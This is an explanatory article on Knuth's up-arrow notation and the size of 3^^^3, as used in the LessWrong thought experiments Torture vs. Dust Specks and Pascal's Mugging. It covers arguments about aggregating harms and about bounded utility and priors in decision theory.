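# Knuth's up-arrow notation and the number 3^^^3 in LessWrong thought experiments

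## How up-arrow notation works and how large 3^^^3 is

Up-arrow notation writes very large whole numbers in a few symbols. The computer scientist Donald Knuth published it in 1976, and many people outside mathematics know it from two October 2007 blog posts by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence. In *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger threatens to kill 3^^^^3 people unless he gets five dollars. In *Torture vs. Dust Specks*, the reader chooses between fifty years of torture for one person and a speck of dust in the eye for each of 3^^^3 people. Both posts are archived on LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and decision-making, where the caret ^ stands for Knuth's arrow.

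### The rule and the first values

The notation carries on a pattern from school arithmetic. Multiplication is repeated addition, and exponentiation is repeated multiplication. Knuth writes exponentiation with one arrow, so 3↑4, or 3^4, is 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. Two arrows stand for repeated exponentiation, three arrows for repeated use of the two-arrow operation, and so on without end. The number on the right always counts copies of the number on the left:

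```
a^^b  = a^(a^(... ^a))      with b copies of a
a^^^b = a^^(a^^(... ^^a))   with b copies of a
```

The same rule has a recursive form, which is the one a computer needs. Write ↑ᵏ for k arrows. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation. For two or more arrows, a ↑ᵏ 1 is simply a, and for larger b

a ↑ᵏ b = a ↑ᵏ⁻¹ (a ↑ᵏ (b − 1)).

Each use of the rule either lowers b or removes an arrow, so the calculation always ends in plain exponents, though it may take a very long time.

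Evaluation runs from right to left. Grouping doesn't affect the result of addition or multiplication, but it can greatly change the result of exponentiation. 3^(3^3) is 3^27, which is more than seven trillion, while (3^3)^3 is 27^3, or 19,683. Grouping from the left only multiplies the exponents, giving 3^9, whereas grouping from the right makes each result the exponent of the next step, which causes the explosive growth.

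The three values that matter most are then:

```
3^3   = 27
3^^3  = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987
3^^^3 = 3^^(3^^3) = 3^^7,625,597,484,987
```

The number 3^^3 is 7,625,597,484,987, a little under a thousand times the present human population. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, 3^(3^(3^...)), with that many threes in it. Building the tower up from the top, one level at a time, helps show how much larger 3^^^3 is than 3^^3, which is easy to miss.

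| Levels in the tower | Value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3^3 = 27 |
| 3 | 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987 |
| 4 | 3^7,625,597,484,987, a number with about 3.64 trillion digits |
| 5 | a number whose count of digits itself has about 3.64 trillion digits |

The figure in the fourth row comes from multiplying the exponent by the base-10 logarithm of 3, about 0.477. Ten billion printed digits would make a stack of paper a thousand feet high, according to Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025), so the fourth level would need a stack about 69 miles high. Nobody could print the fifth, because it has far more digits than the known universe has atoms (roughly 10^80, according to Vladimir_Nesov's LessWrong wiki entry *Knuth's Up-Arrow Notation*). A googolplex, which is 10 to the power of a googol (10^100), falls between the fourth level and the fifth. Reaching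 3^^^3 takes another 7,625,597,484,982 levels after the fifth.

A fourth arrow repeats the procedure: 3^^^^3 = 3^^^(3^^^3). This number appears in a list that begins with 3 and in which each later entry is a tower of threes as high as the entry before it. The second entry is 3^^3, a tower of three threes. The third is 3^^^3, a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes. Entry number 3^^^3 is 3^^^^3. Commenters under *Pascal's Mugging* sometimes write three arrows where the mugger used four. The slip seldom harms their arguments, though 3^^^3 is negligible compared with 3^^^^3.

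### Where the operations came from, and what Knuth wanted them for

Knuth's arrows are a notation for operations that Reuben Goodstein had already described in *Transfinite Ordinals in Recursive Number Theory* (1947). Goodstein's sequence starts with counting up by one and continues through addition, multiplication, exponentiation and the operations beyond it. He also suggested names that mathematicians still use, including tetration for the two-arrow operation and pentation for the three-arrow one. Wilhelm Ackermann had used an endless series of such operations in 1928, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's essay *Who Can Name the Bigger Number?* Ackermann wanted a sequence that a mechanical procedure could plainly compute but that grew faster than every function in the class some mathematicians then equated with the computable functions.

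In *Mathematics and Computer Science*, an article for the journal *Science*, Knuth (1976) wanted to persuade readers that finite quantities deserve the respect people usually keep for infinity. His main example was 10↑↑↑↑3, which is the mugger's number with a ten in place of the first three. It equals 10↑↑↑(10↑↑↑10). The innermost part of the bracket, 10↑↑10, is a tower of ten tens. The value of that tower gives the height of the next one, and seven more towers follow in the same way. Knuth gave the result a special letter because he thought an ordinary one would not do for something so immense. He then pointed out that the full number is a chain of that many tens joined by double arrows. He judged this number beyond human comprehension, but very small as finite numbers go, since "almost all finite numbers are larger than this".

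He compared this with the size of the universe. He imagined a cube 40 billion light years on each side, a generous size for the universe as astronomers then knew it, and filled it with little cubes 10^-13 centimetres across, smaller than protons and neutrons. About 4 × 10^41 of them fit along each edge, so the whole cube holds fewer than 10^125. Astronomers now give the observable universe a diameter of about 93 billion light years, which would raise the count roughly thirteenfold, adding about one digit. The fourth level of the 3^^^3 tower has trillions more digits than either figure.

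Knuth used the 10^125 figure again later in the article. He described a logical language for statements about whole numbers, so simple that a finite procedure can settle whether any statement in it is true. Meyer and Stockmeyer had proved in 1974 that an electrical circuit able to settle every such statement of up to 617 symbols needs at least 10^125 components. The problem is finite and solvable in principle, but nobody will ever build the circuit. Knuth therefore concluded that the line between realistic and unrealistic matters more than the line between finite and infinite.

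By that standard 3^^^3 is extremely unrealistic, and no universe like the one Knuth measured has room for 3^^^3 people. But one advantage it has over infinity in a thought experiment is that ordinary arithmetic applies to it. Half of 3^^^3 is smaller than 3^^^3, and dividing it, taking its logarithm, or multiplying it by a probability gives a definite answer.

### Why ordinary factors disappear

In decision theory, a *utility* is a number for how good or bad an outcome is. The *expected utility* of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An action with a 30% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 70% chance of one worth −2 has an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−2) = 1.6. A *prior probability* is the probability someone gives to a hypothesis before seeing the evidence, such as the probability they give to a passer-by having magic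 powers before he claims to have them.

In calculations of this kind, 3^^^3 outweighs any factor that people would normally think of. Dividing it by a googolplex, or 10^(10^100), subtracts 10^100 from its base-10 logarithm. But that logarithm is about 0.477 times a tower of 7,625,597,484,986 threes, only one level shorter than the original tower, and 10^100 is a far smaller fraction of it than a grain of sand is of a beach. Even taking the square root of 3^^^3, which halves the logarithm, lowers the logarithm of the logarithm by only about 0.3.

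Aaronson joked about this property in a June 2025 blog post, *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*. A journalist had asked him for an intuitive picture of 10^^10,000,000, a tower of ten million tens. He replied that 10^^10,000,000 grains of sand would fill about 10^^10,000,000 copies of the observable universe. A reader asked whether that meant one grain per universe. Aaronson explained that a universe holds perhaps 10^100 grains, but the best short name for 10^^10,000,000 divided by 10^100 is still 10^^10,000,000.

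3^^^3 divided by a googolplex is a googolplex times smaller than 3^^^3, and the difference would matter to anyone choosing which of the two numbers of people to harm. The two look alike only when each is compared with something of ordinary size, and both thought experiments involve that kind of comparison. If fifty years of torture is a googolplex times as bad as a dust speck, and the badness of the specks adds up, then 3^^^3 specks are still worse by a margin too large to express in any notation weaker than up-arrows. *Pascal's Mugging* multiplies 3^^^^3 by a tiny probability, written as a decimal point, a run of zeros as long as the Bible and then a 1. The Bible is a few million characters long, so this takes only a few million off the logarithm of 3^^^^3, and Yudkowsky gives the product as "pretty much 3^^^^3".

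This is also why neither argument depends on careful estimates. Whether someone thinks torture is a trillion or a googolplex times as bad as a speck, adding up the harms makes the specks worse. To reject that conclusion, they have to dispute something other than the ratio, such as whether the harms add up at all.

### Why so large a number is so cheap to describe

The other property concerns information. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a program can say "print a million zeros". A million random coin flips have high complexity, because no program does much better than listing them. By this measure 3^^^3 is a simple object. In the programming language Python, the whole recursive rule and the request for the number fit into two lines and fewer than a hundred characters:

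```
up = lambda a, k, b: a**b if k == 1 else a if b == 1 else up(a, k-1, up(a, k, b-1))
up(3, 3, 3)
```

Changing the middle 3 in the second line to a 4 gives a program of the same length for 3^^^^3. No actual computer could finish either calculation, but Kolmogorov complexity counts only the length of the program, not the time or memory it would use.

Much shorter programs exceed both numbers. In the busy beaver game, players look for the Turing machine with a given number of rules that runs longest before it stops. (A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape.) Quanta Magazine reports that in June 2025 a contributor with the pseudonym mxdys found a six-rule machine that stops after more than 2↑↑↑5 steps. The machine takes 60 bits to write down. Evaluating 2↑↑↑5 from the inside gives 2↑↑2 = 4, then 2↑↑4 = 65,536, and finally a tower of twos 2↑↑65,536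 levels high, compared with 7.6 trillion levels for 3^^^3. Later analysis raised the bound to more than 10^^(10^^(10^^8)) steps, and according to the bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* the machine still held the record in November 2026.

*The Largest Number Representable in 64 Bits* (Tromp, 2026) proves that a 49-bit program in a different language, which takes the space of seven typed characters, outputs a number greater than Graham's number. Graham's number comes from combinatorics and is constructed in 64 steps. The first step gives 3↑↑↑↑3, the mugger's number, and each later step uses as many arrows as the value of the step before. The program's output is therefore far larger than both of Yudkowsky's numbers, although it does not print either of them.

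Python, Turing machines and Tromp's language give different lengths, and someone could even invent a language in which a single bit means 3^^^3. Tromp calls this sort of thing cheating, and points to the invariance theorem, the standard answer to the concern that such differences make the measure arbitrary. By this theorem, there are optimal languages whose shortest descriptions are longer than those of any other language by at most a fixed number of bits. This limit depends on the other language but not on the object described, so it stays the same however large the numbers grow.

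Most large numbers are not simple. Fewer than 2^1,001 programs have a length of 1,000 bits or less, so fewer than 2^1,001 whole numbers have a complexity of 1,000 bits or less. Nearly all the numbers between 1 and 3^^^3 therefore have no description much shorter than their own digits, and no person or machine will ever single one of them out. 3^^^3 is a rare exception because it can be written in a few symbols. In the mugger's case, adding one more arrow makes the stakes vastly larger but barely lengthens the claim.

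## Adding up small harms: torture versus dust specks

Yudkowsky posted the dilemma on 30 October 2007. It is a choice between one person being horribly tortured for fifty years, "without hope or rest", and 3^^^3 people each getting a dust speck in the eye. He chose the speck as the least bad thing that can happen to someone. It irritates the eye for a fraction of a second, barely long enough to notice before a blink clears it. The reader will not personally suffer either harm.

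The puzzle assumes that the specks have no side effects. Early commenters pointed out that some of the 3^^^3 people would be driving, and Yudkowsky later confirmed that the puzzle excludes car crashes and other distant consequences. Without this exclusion, even if only one speck in a googolplex led to an accident, the number of victims would still look much like 3^^^3, and the choice would be between one ruined life and an immense number of them.

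Yudkowsky ended the post by calling the answer obvious, but he didn't give it. He told a reader that he had guessed other people would find a different answer obvious and didn't want to prejudice them. Most early commenters chose the specks. The economist Robin Hanson, who wrote for Overcoming Bias, the blog where the post first appeared, replied that the obvious answer was torture, "all else equal", and that nobody else in 26 comments had said so. One commenter protested that he and another reader already had. Yudkowsky chose torture in January 2008, in the post *Circular Altruism*.

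### Adding the specks up

The simplest argument for choosing the torture assumes that a speck is slightly bad, that equal harms to different people add up, and that fifty years of torture is finitely bad. If a speck has badness s and the torture has badness T, then N specks have badness N × s, which exceeds T when N is greater than T/s.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that harms add up, and Paul Gowder complained that Yudkowsky had relied on such intuitions without arguing for them. Yudkowsky (2008) replied in *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"* that two independent occurrences of a harm, to people who don't interact, are exactly twice as bad as one. He based this on the simpler idea that the value of saving a life here doesn't depend on how many people are alive on the other side of the universe, or on how well they are doing. If each life counts the same whatever else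 exists, saving three lives is worth three times as much as saving one.

It matters that the harms being added are independent. A LessWrong commenter imagined aliens who kill half of a population of 300 million, wait for it to recover, and do this four times. They kill 600 million people, yet killing all 300 million at once seems worse. Killing everyone at once also prevents every later generation, so the 300 million deaths are not independent harms. Dust specks in separate people's eyes have no joint effect of this kind.

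Another commenter tried to put a number on T/s. Suppose that people have ten perceptions a second and can distinguish twenty levels of discomfort, with no discomfort at the bottom, a speck just above it and torture at the top. The commenter took each moment of torture to be 2^19, or 524,288, times as bad as a speck. (If each level is twice as bad as the one below, only eighteen doublings separate the speck from the torture, which would halve the answer.) Fifty years is about 1.58 billion seconds, or 15.8 billion perceptions. The comment's figure of 1.5 billion leaves out the factor of ten. The corrected sum is

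15.8 × 10^9 × 524,288 ≈ 8 × 10^15

so about 8 × 10^15 specks already match the torture, roughly a million for every person now alive.

The assumptions about the brain are guesses, but 3^^^3 is so large that better guesses would not change the result. Yudkowsky wrote that he had used "a number large enough to make math unnecessary". An opponent can still avoid the conclusion by stipulating that a speck is almost harmless, as one commenter did by setting its badness at one over Graham's number. But nothing known about pain suggests such a ratio, and Yudkowsky could always increase the number of people.

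### The spectrum argument

A *spectrum argument* moves from a severe harm to a trivial one in small steps, each adding many more victims. It assumes only that at every step, some larger number of slightly milder harms is worse than the harms before, and that "worse than" is transitive, meaning that if A is worse than B, and B than C, A must also be worse than C. It doesn't require a numerical scale of badness, nor does it require that torturing two people for one day each be as bad as torturing one person for two days.

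In *Circular Altruism*, Yudkowsky compared torturing one person for fifty years with torturing a googol people for one second less than fifty years each. Nearly everyone would rather spare the googol people. He then repeated the step, slightly reducing the harm and multiplying the number of victims by a googol each time, until the harm was only a dust speck. Someone who agrees at every step but still prefers the specks to the original torture has circular preferences, which Yudkowsky likened to driving from San Jose to San Francisco to Oakland and back to San Jose.

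A later commenter made the steps even more lopsided, with a googolplex times as many victims for each second removed:

| Length of torture | Number of victims |
|---|---|
| 50 years | 1 |
| 50 years less 1 second | 10^(10^100) |
| 50 years less 2 seconds | 10^(2 × 10^100) |
| 1 second | about 10^(1.6 × 10^109) |

The last row comes from about 1.58 billion steps, each adding 10^100 to the exponent. The result is still smaller than a tower of five 3s.

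A second of torture is still worse than a dust speck, but one critic objected that a millisecond is too short for a brain to undergo anything like torture. The remaining steps therefore have to lower the intensity instead of the duration. Even a billion such steps, each multiplying the number of victims by a googolplex, would bring the total to only about 10^(2.6 × 10^109). That is less than a tower of five 3s, whereas 3^^^3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion 3s.

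The argument also works with numbers far smaller than 3^^^3. In *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) starts with one person in scalding water at 200 degrees Fahrenheit. A hundred people in water at 199.99 degrees is worse, and 10,000 people at 199.98 degrees is worse again. After 9,000 such steps, 10^18,000 people are in water at 110 degrees, an uncomfortably hot bath. Anyone who accepts transitivity but denies that this is worse than the one scalding has to accept that at some step a hundredth of a degree matters more than any increase in the number of victims.

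### A risk that each person would take

A third argument starts from what people would choose for themselves. James Miller, a commenter on the original post, compared getting a speck in the eye, blinking in time to keep it out, and facing an added 1/3^^^3 chance of fifty years of torture. Most people would rather blink than get the speck. But shutting their eyes makes them very slightly easier for a sadist to kidnap, and that added risk is far greater than 1/3^^^3. People therefore already accept a larger risk of torture to avoid a speck. If all 3^^^3 people accept the 1/3^^^3 chance instead of the speck, and a lottery chooses who is tortured, everyone avoids the speck and one person is tortured.

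The philosopher Alastair Norcross reached a similar result with everyday numbers in *Great harms from small benefits grow* (1998). He argued that it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since the risks amount to five expected deaths. It is also better for the five million to run that risk than for each to have a moderate headache for a day. By transitivity, one death is better than five million such headaches.

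Someone might object that agreeing to the lottery beforehand is no comfort to the person who loses it. Bentham's Bulldog adapted an argument by the philosopher Michael Huemer that doesn't rely on anyone's agreement. Preventing a stubbed toe for everyone on Earth seems better than removing a one in Rayo's number chance of one person being tortured, where Rayo's number is far larger than Graham's number. Suppose the same choice arises in that many galaxies, none of which can affect another. If preventing the stubbed toes is better in each galaxy, it should be better overall, even though the risks now add up to about one expected torture.

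Ibrahim Dagher, who defends a limit on summed harms, told Bentham's Bulldog that this was the argument that really worried him. He would still choose a slightly worse speck for certain over a world where one person is tortured, everyone else gets an ordinary speck, and his chance of being the one tortured is one in Rayo's number. Two days later, in *Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks*, Bentham's Bulldog replied that the same preference would make it a mistake to scratch an itchy nose if doing so raised the chance of torture by one in a googolplex. One reader answered that equally remote chances of great joy might cancel such risks. That may prevent paralysis in ordinary life, but it doesn't help in the lottery, where the extra risk of torture comes with no matching chance of joy.

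### Specks that count for nothing

Many commenters thought that a speck's badness rounds down to zero, so 3^^^3 specks add up to zero too. One of them then imagined a million people getting one speck per second for the rest of their lives. He chose torture over that, and concluded that a single speck must be slightly bad. This doesn't quite follow because, as another commenter answered, a glass of water is harmless even though drinking ten litres in an hour can kill.

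Another commenter quoted Benjamin Franklin, who wrote that dust in one person's eye is a small matter, but that a populous city and "frequent repetitions" give it weight. Franklin was describing many people who each get dust in their eyes repeatedly. In the dilemma, each person gets only one speck, so evidence about repeated irritation in one eye can't settle it.

Still, this objection applies only to the example of a dust speck. Anyone who thinks a speck is harmless can replace it with the mildest harm they do count, perhaps a hiccup or a stubbed toe, and keep the number of people at 3^^^3.

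### Harms in separate lives

A more serious objection is that nobody experiences the total harm. A commenter on *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* described a trillion specks in a trillion eyes as "a trillion isolated events", whereas one person suffers all of the torture.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave the best-known example of this kind in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, getting extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him at once only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon thought they should do so however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint that compares with Jones's.

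Taken strictly, however, the point about separate minds also implies that two tortures are no worse than one, since nobody feels both. The philosopher John Taurek defended a similar view in 1977, but most people think the numbers matter when the harms are alike. Philosophers have therefore looked for a rule that adds some harms and not others, an approach known as limited aggregation. Frances Kamm outlined such a rule in 2007, according to *On the Moral Importance of Numbers*, and *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) developed it in detail.

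Under Voorhoeve's principle, a rescuer adds up the claims on each side and helps the side with the larger total, but counts only claims close enough in strength to the strongest competing claim. A large number of people facing life confined to bed can outweigh one death, but no number of very minor harms can. *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize* (Voorhoeve, 2017) proposed that a claim is close enough only if one could sympathise with the person's wish to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. It is hard to sympathise with someone who would let a stranger suffer fifty years of torture to keep dust out of her own eye, so this test excludes the claims of all 3^^^3 people facing dust specks.

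The principle fits common judgements well, and Voorhoeve reports a survey in which a substantial majority shared judgements of this kind. But it runs into difficulty with a spectrum of harms from torture down to dust specks. Neighbouring harms are always close enough to count against each other, so a rescuer who compares two stages at a time will allow one torture to prevent many slightly shorter ones, and so on down to the specks. Yet the same rescuer will spare the torture victim when comparing torture directly with specks, which completes the circle Yudkowsky describes. A defender can answer that the principle is about whom to help, not which outcome is worse, and that which claims count may properly depend on the options available. This avoids a contradiction, but it makes the rescuer's choice depend on which options happen to be on offer.

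### Torture in a class of its own

Some philosophers accept that small harms add up but deny that any number of them can equal a great one. Under *lexical priority*, the more serious harm settles the comparison and the lesser one only breaks ties, just as later letters affect the order of words in a dictionary only when the earlier letters match. *Headaches, Lives and Value* (Dorsey, 2009) defends this kind of view for death, arguing from an account of human well-being that no number of headaches outweighs the loss of a good life.

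Critics of Bentham's Bulldog offered analogies from physics, such as that a trillion raindrops at 20°C never add up to the temperature of a plasma bolt at 10,000°C. Heat does add up, though, and a trillion raindrops hold a great deal of it. The analogy shows that some quantities can't be summed, which nobody disputes, but it doesn't establish whether badness is one of them.

Yudkowsky's main objection was that the lower tier would never affect a decision, because almost every action slightly changes the chance of something terrible in the upper tier. He borrowed an example from the computer scientist Peter Norvig. If Isaac Asimov's fictional robots gave strict priority to their law against harming humans, they would never act on their other laws, because some tiny risk to a human would always decide the case. People don't live this way. Norcross (1997), in *Comparing harms*, pointed out that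 a lower speed limit would save lives, yet most people accept some extra deaths for the convenience of many drivers.

The view also needs a boundary. A commenter named Raph proposed drawing it at the point where pain becomes unbearable and the sufferer would do anything to stop it. Bentham's Bulldog replied that a tiny change in temperature, or even in the colour of the light in the room, might push a pain across that line. It is hard to believe that such a small change could matter more than any number of pains just below the line.

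### Giving up transitivity

In the 1990s, Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels drew a more radical conclusion from spectrum arguments, that "worse than" is not transitive. They accepted that each step makes things worse and that the last stage is still better than the first. Some of their cases take place within one very long life, ranging from a period of agony to a mild pain of enormous duration. The same person bears every harm in those cases, so an appeal to separate lives can't explain the puzzle away.

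The usual reply is the *money pump*. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a penny for each trade to a preferred item, and after three trades will have the original item and three cents less. Bentham's Bulldog added an argument about combinations. Suppose that A is better than B, B than C, and C than A, and compare having A and B with having B and C. The first pair is better if we match A with B and B with C, because each item in it is better than its match. But the second pair is better if we match B with B and A with C, because the B's are equal and C is better than A. So anyone who gives up transitivity must also give up the principle that a combination with better parts is better overall.

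Bentham's Bulldog credits a further problem to the philosopher Theron Pummer, who compares each level of pain directly with the original torture instead of with the level next to it. Enough people suffering pain just below the torture would be worse than the one torture, but on Temkin and Rachels's view no number of dust specks would be. The answer must therefore change between two neighbouring levels of pain, and this argument does not rely on transitivity. For Temkin and Rachels, giving up transitivity is a major concession, and it still leaves them with the sharp line that made lexical priority hard to believe.

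### A limit on the total

The total badness of the specks might instead approach a limit. If the first speck has badness 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/4 and so on, the total never exceeds 2. Dagher calls his version of this view bounded aggregation, though he gives the ordinary additive view a probability of about 0.4.

A limit on the total badness of each kind of pain can soften the sharp line. Suppose the total can approach, but never reach, ten times the badness of a single case. One torture of badness 100 is then less bad than many slightly milder tortures of badness 99, whose total can approach 990. But once the worse tortures total 995, no number of the milder ones can match them. The total for specks of badness 1 always stays below 10, so no number of specks is as bad as one torture. The spectrum argument therefore fails only at stages that already have many victims.

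This view is also consistent, though Yudkowsky seemed to deny that when he revised *Circular Altruism* as *Feeling Moral*. He replaced the torture with a shark attack and the specks with hiccups, and wrote that anyone who gives hiccups any negative value must, "on pain of decision-theoretic incoherence", accept that enough of them would be as bad as the attack. But a person can put a limit on the total badness of hiccups, rank every outcome accordingly and maximise expected utility without having circular preferences. Such a person rejects Yudkowsky's other assumption, that the badness of a harm doesn't depend on how many similar harms exist elsewhere.

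The size of 3^^^3 gives one reason to reject adding up the harms. By a standard physical bound on information, a human brain has at most about 10^(10^42) distinguishable states, so nearly all of the 3^^^3 people would have to be exact duplicates of one another. Some commenters doubted that a duplicate's speck adds any harm. This doubt applies only to the largest numbers, since the hot-water version needs just 10^18,000 people, who could all be different.

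Bentham's Bulldog rejected a limit because it would make one person's headache matter less if enough aliens in distant galaxies had headaches too. If the limit also applies to torture, then with enough torture elsewhere, one more victim on Earth would add less badness than the first dust speck did. A reader defending the limit replied that every speck can be equally bad for the person who gets it, even if the overall value levels off. On that view later victims suffer no less, but anyone deciding whether to prevent their pain would still have to know how many strangers they couldn't help were suffering.

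## Pascal's mugging: prior probabilities and bounded utility

Yudkowsky posted *Pascal's Mugging* on 19 October 2007, eleven days before the dust-speck dilemma. In it, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if he doesn't get it. If he is telling the truth, our world is a computer simulation and he has access to whatever runs it. Unlike the victims in the dust-speck dilemma, whose existence is stipulated, these people almost certainly don't exist, and the question is how much a tiny chance of their existing should count.

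Most people would keep their money, but Yudkowsky was worried about an artificial intelligence that did the calculation instead. He imagined one that used an approximation of Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor that gives simpler hypotheses higher prior probabilities. Each extra bit in the shortest description of a hypothesis halves its prior, so a 20-bit hypothesis starts at about one in a million. Even after this complexity penalty, 3^^^^3 deaths would outweigh everything else the AI knew about, including the fate of the Earth.

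Several commenters replied that the stranger might just as well kill the people if he *does* get the money, so the two possibilities cancel. But they cancel only if their probabilities are exactly equal. If the probabilities differ by even one part in 2^googolplex, multiplying the difference by 3^^^^3 still gives roughly 3^^^^3. Solomonoff induction does not guarantee that two different hypotheses have exactly equal probabilities, and the stranger's words are at least weak evidence for one over the other.

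### Why the complexity penalty is too weak

Yudkowsky returned to the problem in 2013 in *Pascal's Muggle*, with smaller numbers and a mugger who offers to save lives instead of threatening them. Suppose the mugger offers to save a googol lives for five dollars. A full description of the hypothesis that his offer is genuine should take more than 332 bits, because it has to cover the physics of his home universe and his state of mind. A 332-bit hypothesis has a prior probability of 2^-332, or about 10^-100, which gives the offer an expected value of about one life. Every ten additional bits divide that value by roughly a thousand.

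Then the mugger raises the offer to a googolplex. To offset that, the claim's description would have to be about 3.3 × 10^100 bits long, far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe, but it is barely longer than before. A description of b bits lowers the claim's prior probability by a factor of 2^b, but b bits are enough to name numbers that grow far faster than 2^b.

This is why Yudkowsky objected to the best-known academic version of the story. In Nick Bostrom's 2009 dialogue, also called *Pascal's Mugging*, a mugger with no gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet. It holds ten livres, which Pascal values at one happy day. Pascal puts the probability that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise he makes at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected gain is 99 days after subtracting the one day the wallet is worth,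 so Pascal hands it over.

A thousand quadrillion is a quintillion, or 10^18, and 60 bits of complexity are enough to offset it. Yudkowsky said he would happily give a random person less than one chance in 10^18 of being a "Matrix Lord", so this offer wouldn't persuade him. Bostrom's mugger wins because he gets Pascal to name a probability for any promise before saying how large the promise will be. Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal had been more careful and gave much lower odds to a 2,000-fold return on his money than to a tenfold one. A complexity penalty can offset a quintillion days, or even 10^80 lives. It fails only for numbers built by at least two exponentiations, such as a googolplex.

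### When expected utility has no value

An agent that considers every hypothesis can face a worse problem than losing five dollars. Even without a mugger, it assigns some probability to the hypothesis that scratching its nose will save 3^^4 people, and slightly less to the hypothesis that it will save 3^^5. To find the expected utility of any action, the agent has to add up infinitely many such terms, and the sum may not converge.

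Suppose, as a simplified case, that hypothesis n has a prior of 2^-n. If n lives are at stake under hypothesis n, the contributions to the expected number of lives are 1/2, 2/4, 3/8 and so on, which add up to 2. If 2^n lives are at stake, every contribution is 1 and the total grows without limit. If 3^^n lives are at stake, each contribution after the first few is far larger than all the earlier ones combined. Predicting observations avoids this problem because no hypothesis can give an observation a probability above 1.

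Peter de Blanc, a mathematician who had discussed the mugging with Yudkowsky in 2006, proved that the trouble is general. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that feeds whole numbers into an unknown environment and gets whole numbers back. It has tried only finitely many inputs so far. The theorem has three conditions:

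- The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that fits the results so far.
- Each of these functions has a positive probability, and a computable rule gives a positive lower limit for that probability from the function's program.
- The agent's utility for outputs is unbounded, and its absolute value is always at least as large as that of some unbounded computable function.

Under these conditions, the expected utility of every untried input does not converge. For a computable utility function, expected utilities therefore converge if and only if the function is bounded.

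The proof uses a function B related to the busy beaver game. B(x) is the largest output that any of the first x programs gives for the untried input, and B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. De Blanc turns each record-setting program into a hypothesis that reproduces the known results and, for the new input, gives an output whose utility is at least as large as the record in absolute value. This hypothesis's probability has a computable lower bound, so B exceeds one divided by that bound infinitely often. Infinitely many terms of the sum therefore have an absolute value of at least 1, so the sum cannot converge.

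De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extended the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. If the agent's utility depends only on what it perceives and is unbounded in both directions, no policy has a defined expected utility. De Blanc called the restriction to perceptions perhaps the most questionable assumption, since it resembles caring about one's perception of one's family instead of the family itself. He also suggested that an agent might use an uncomputable utility function or consider fewer hypotheses, but thought bounding utility might be simplest.

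### Making large effects improbable

In the comments on the 2007 post, the economist Robin Hanson suggested changing the prior instead, so that situations with many victims have little correlation with what a random person claims to be able to do. Yudkowsky justified this by arguing that if 3^^^^3 people exist, they can't all have sole control over one another's lives. At most a few can, so before looking at any evidence, a person should put their chance of deciding the fate of N people at about 1/N. Yudkowsky called this a leverage penalty. With it, an unsupported claim to save N lives is worth about N × 1/N = 1 life, however large N is.

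One life for five dollars would still be a bargain. Yudkowsky imagined a customer haggling the mugger down to a penny for a five-hundredth of 3^^^3 lives. He therefore kept the complexity penalty too, which makes more complicated hypotheses contribute less and less, so the whole sum should converge. De Blanc's theorem doesn't rule this out, because a hypothesis's probability now depends on how many lives are at stake if it is true, so the probabilities have no computable lower bound.

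A commenter asked what would happen if the stranger threatened 3^^^^^3 pigs. Hanson treats the person being mugged as a random draw from everyone involved, but someone who knows they are human can't be one of the pigs. In his 2013 version, Yudkowsky counts causes instead of people, so the chance that any one cause has a unique influence on N others is about 1/N. This answers the pig objection, but it is less clear that it answers another commenter's example, a single giant mind whose death matters as much as 3^^^^3 human deaths.

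Yudkowsky himself objected that a leverage penalty can make someone impossible to persuade. In *Pascal's Muggle*, the mugger answers a refusal by tearing open the sky and offering to rearrange the planets, but his target still refuses. To overcome a prior of one in a googolplex, the target would need evidence about a googolplex times likelier if the mugger is honest than if he isn't, which is more than any human could receive. Yudkowsky estimated that, over a century, a brain could take in evidence with a likelihood ratio of at most about 10^(10^26) to 1. His assumptions of a megabit per second, with at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of error in each bit, give only about 10^(4 × 10^16) to 1, but either ratio is negligible compared with 3^^^3.

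The same stubbornness would interfere with science. A colleague shows the Muggle, who works at a physics institute, some simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. But if the equations are true, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people, which would give people alive today enormous leverage. The Muggle therefore has to reject the equations whatever the data show.

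More ordinary stakes don't cause this problem. If the reachable universe could support 10^80 centuries of future life, the prior probability that the hundred billion humans who have ever lived would be responsible for it is about 10^-68. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, and Yudkowsky estimates that a glance around the room provides far more.

He also found a partial answer to the mugger. If the torn sky is a billion times more likely when the mugger is honest, Bayes' theorem raises the probability of his honesty from 1/3^^^3 to about 10^9/3^^^3. Multiplying by 3^^^3 lives gives an expected billion lives saved. The person should pay, and would have the same reason to pay if the offer were 3^^^4 lives, because the value of the offer now depends on the strength of the evidence and not on the number the mugger chooses. But Yudkowsky was uneasy about someone seeing the sky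 torn open and paying while still believing that it almost certainly did no good. He thought he would instead revise the prior itself.

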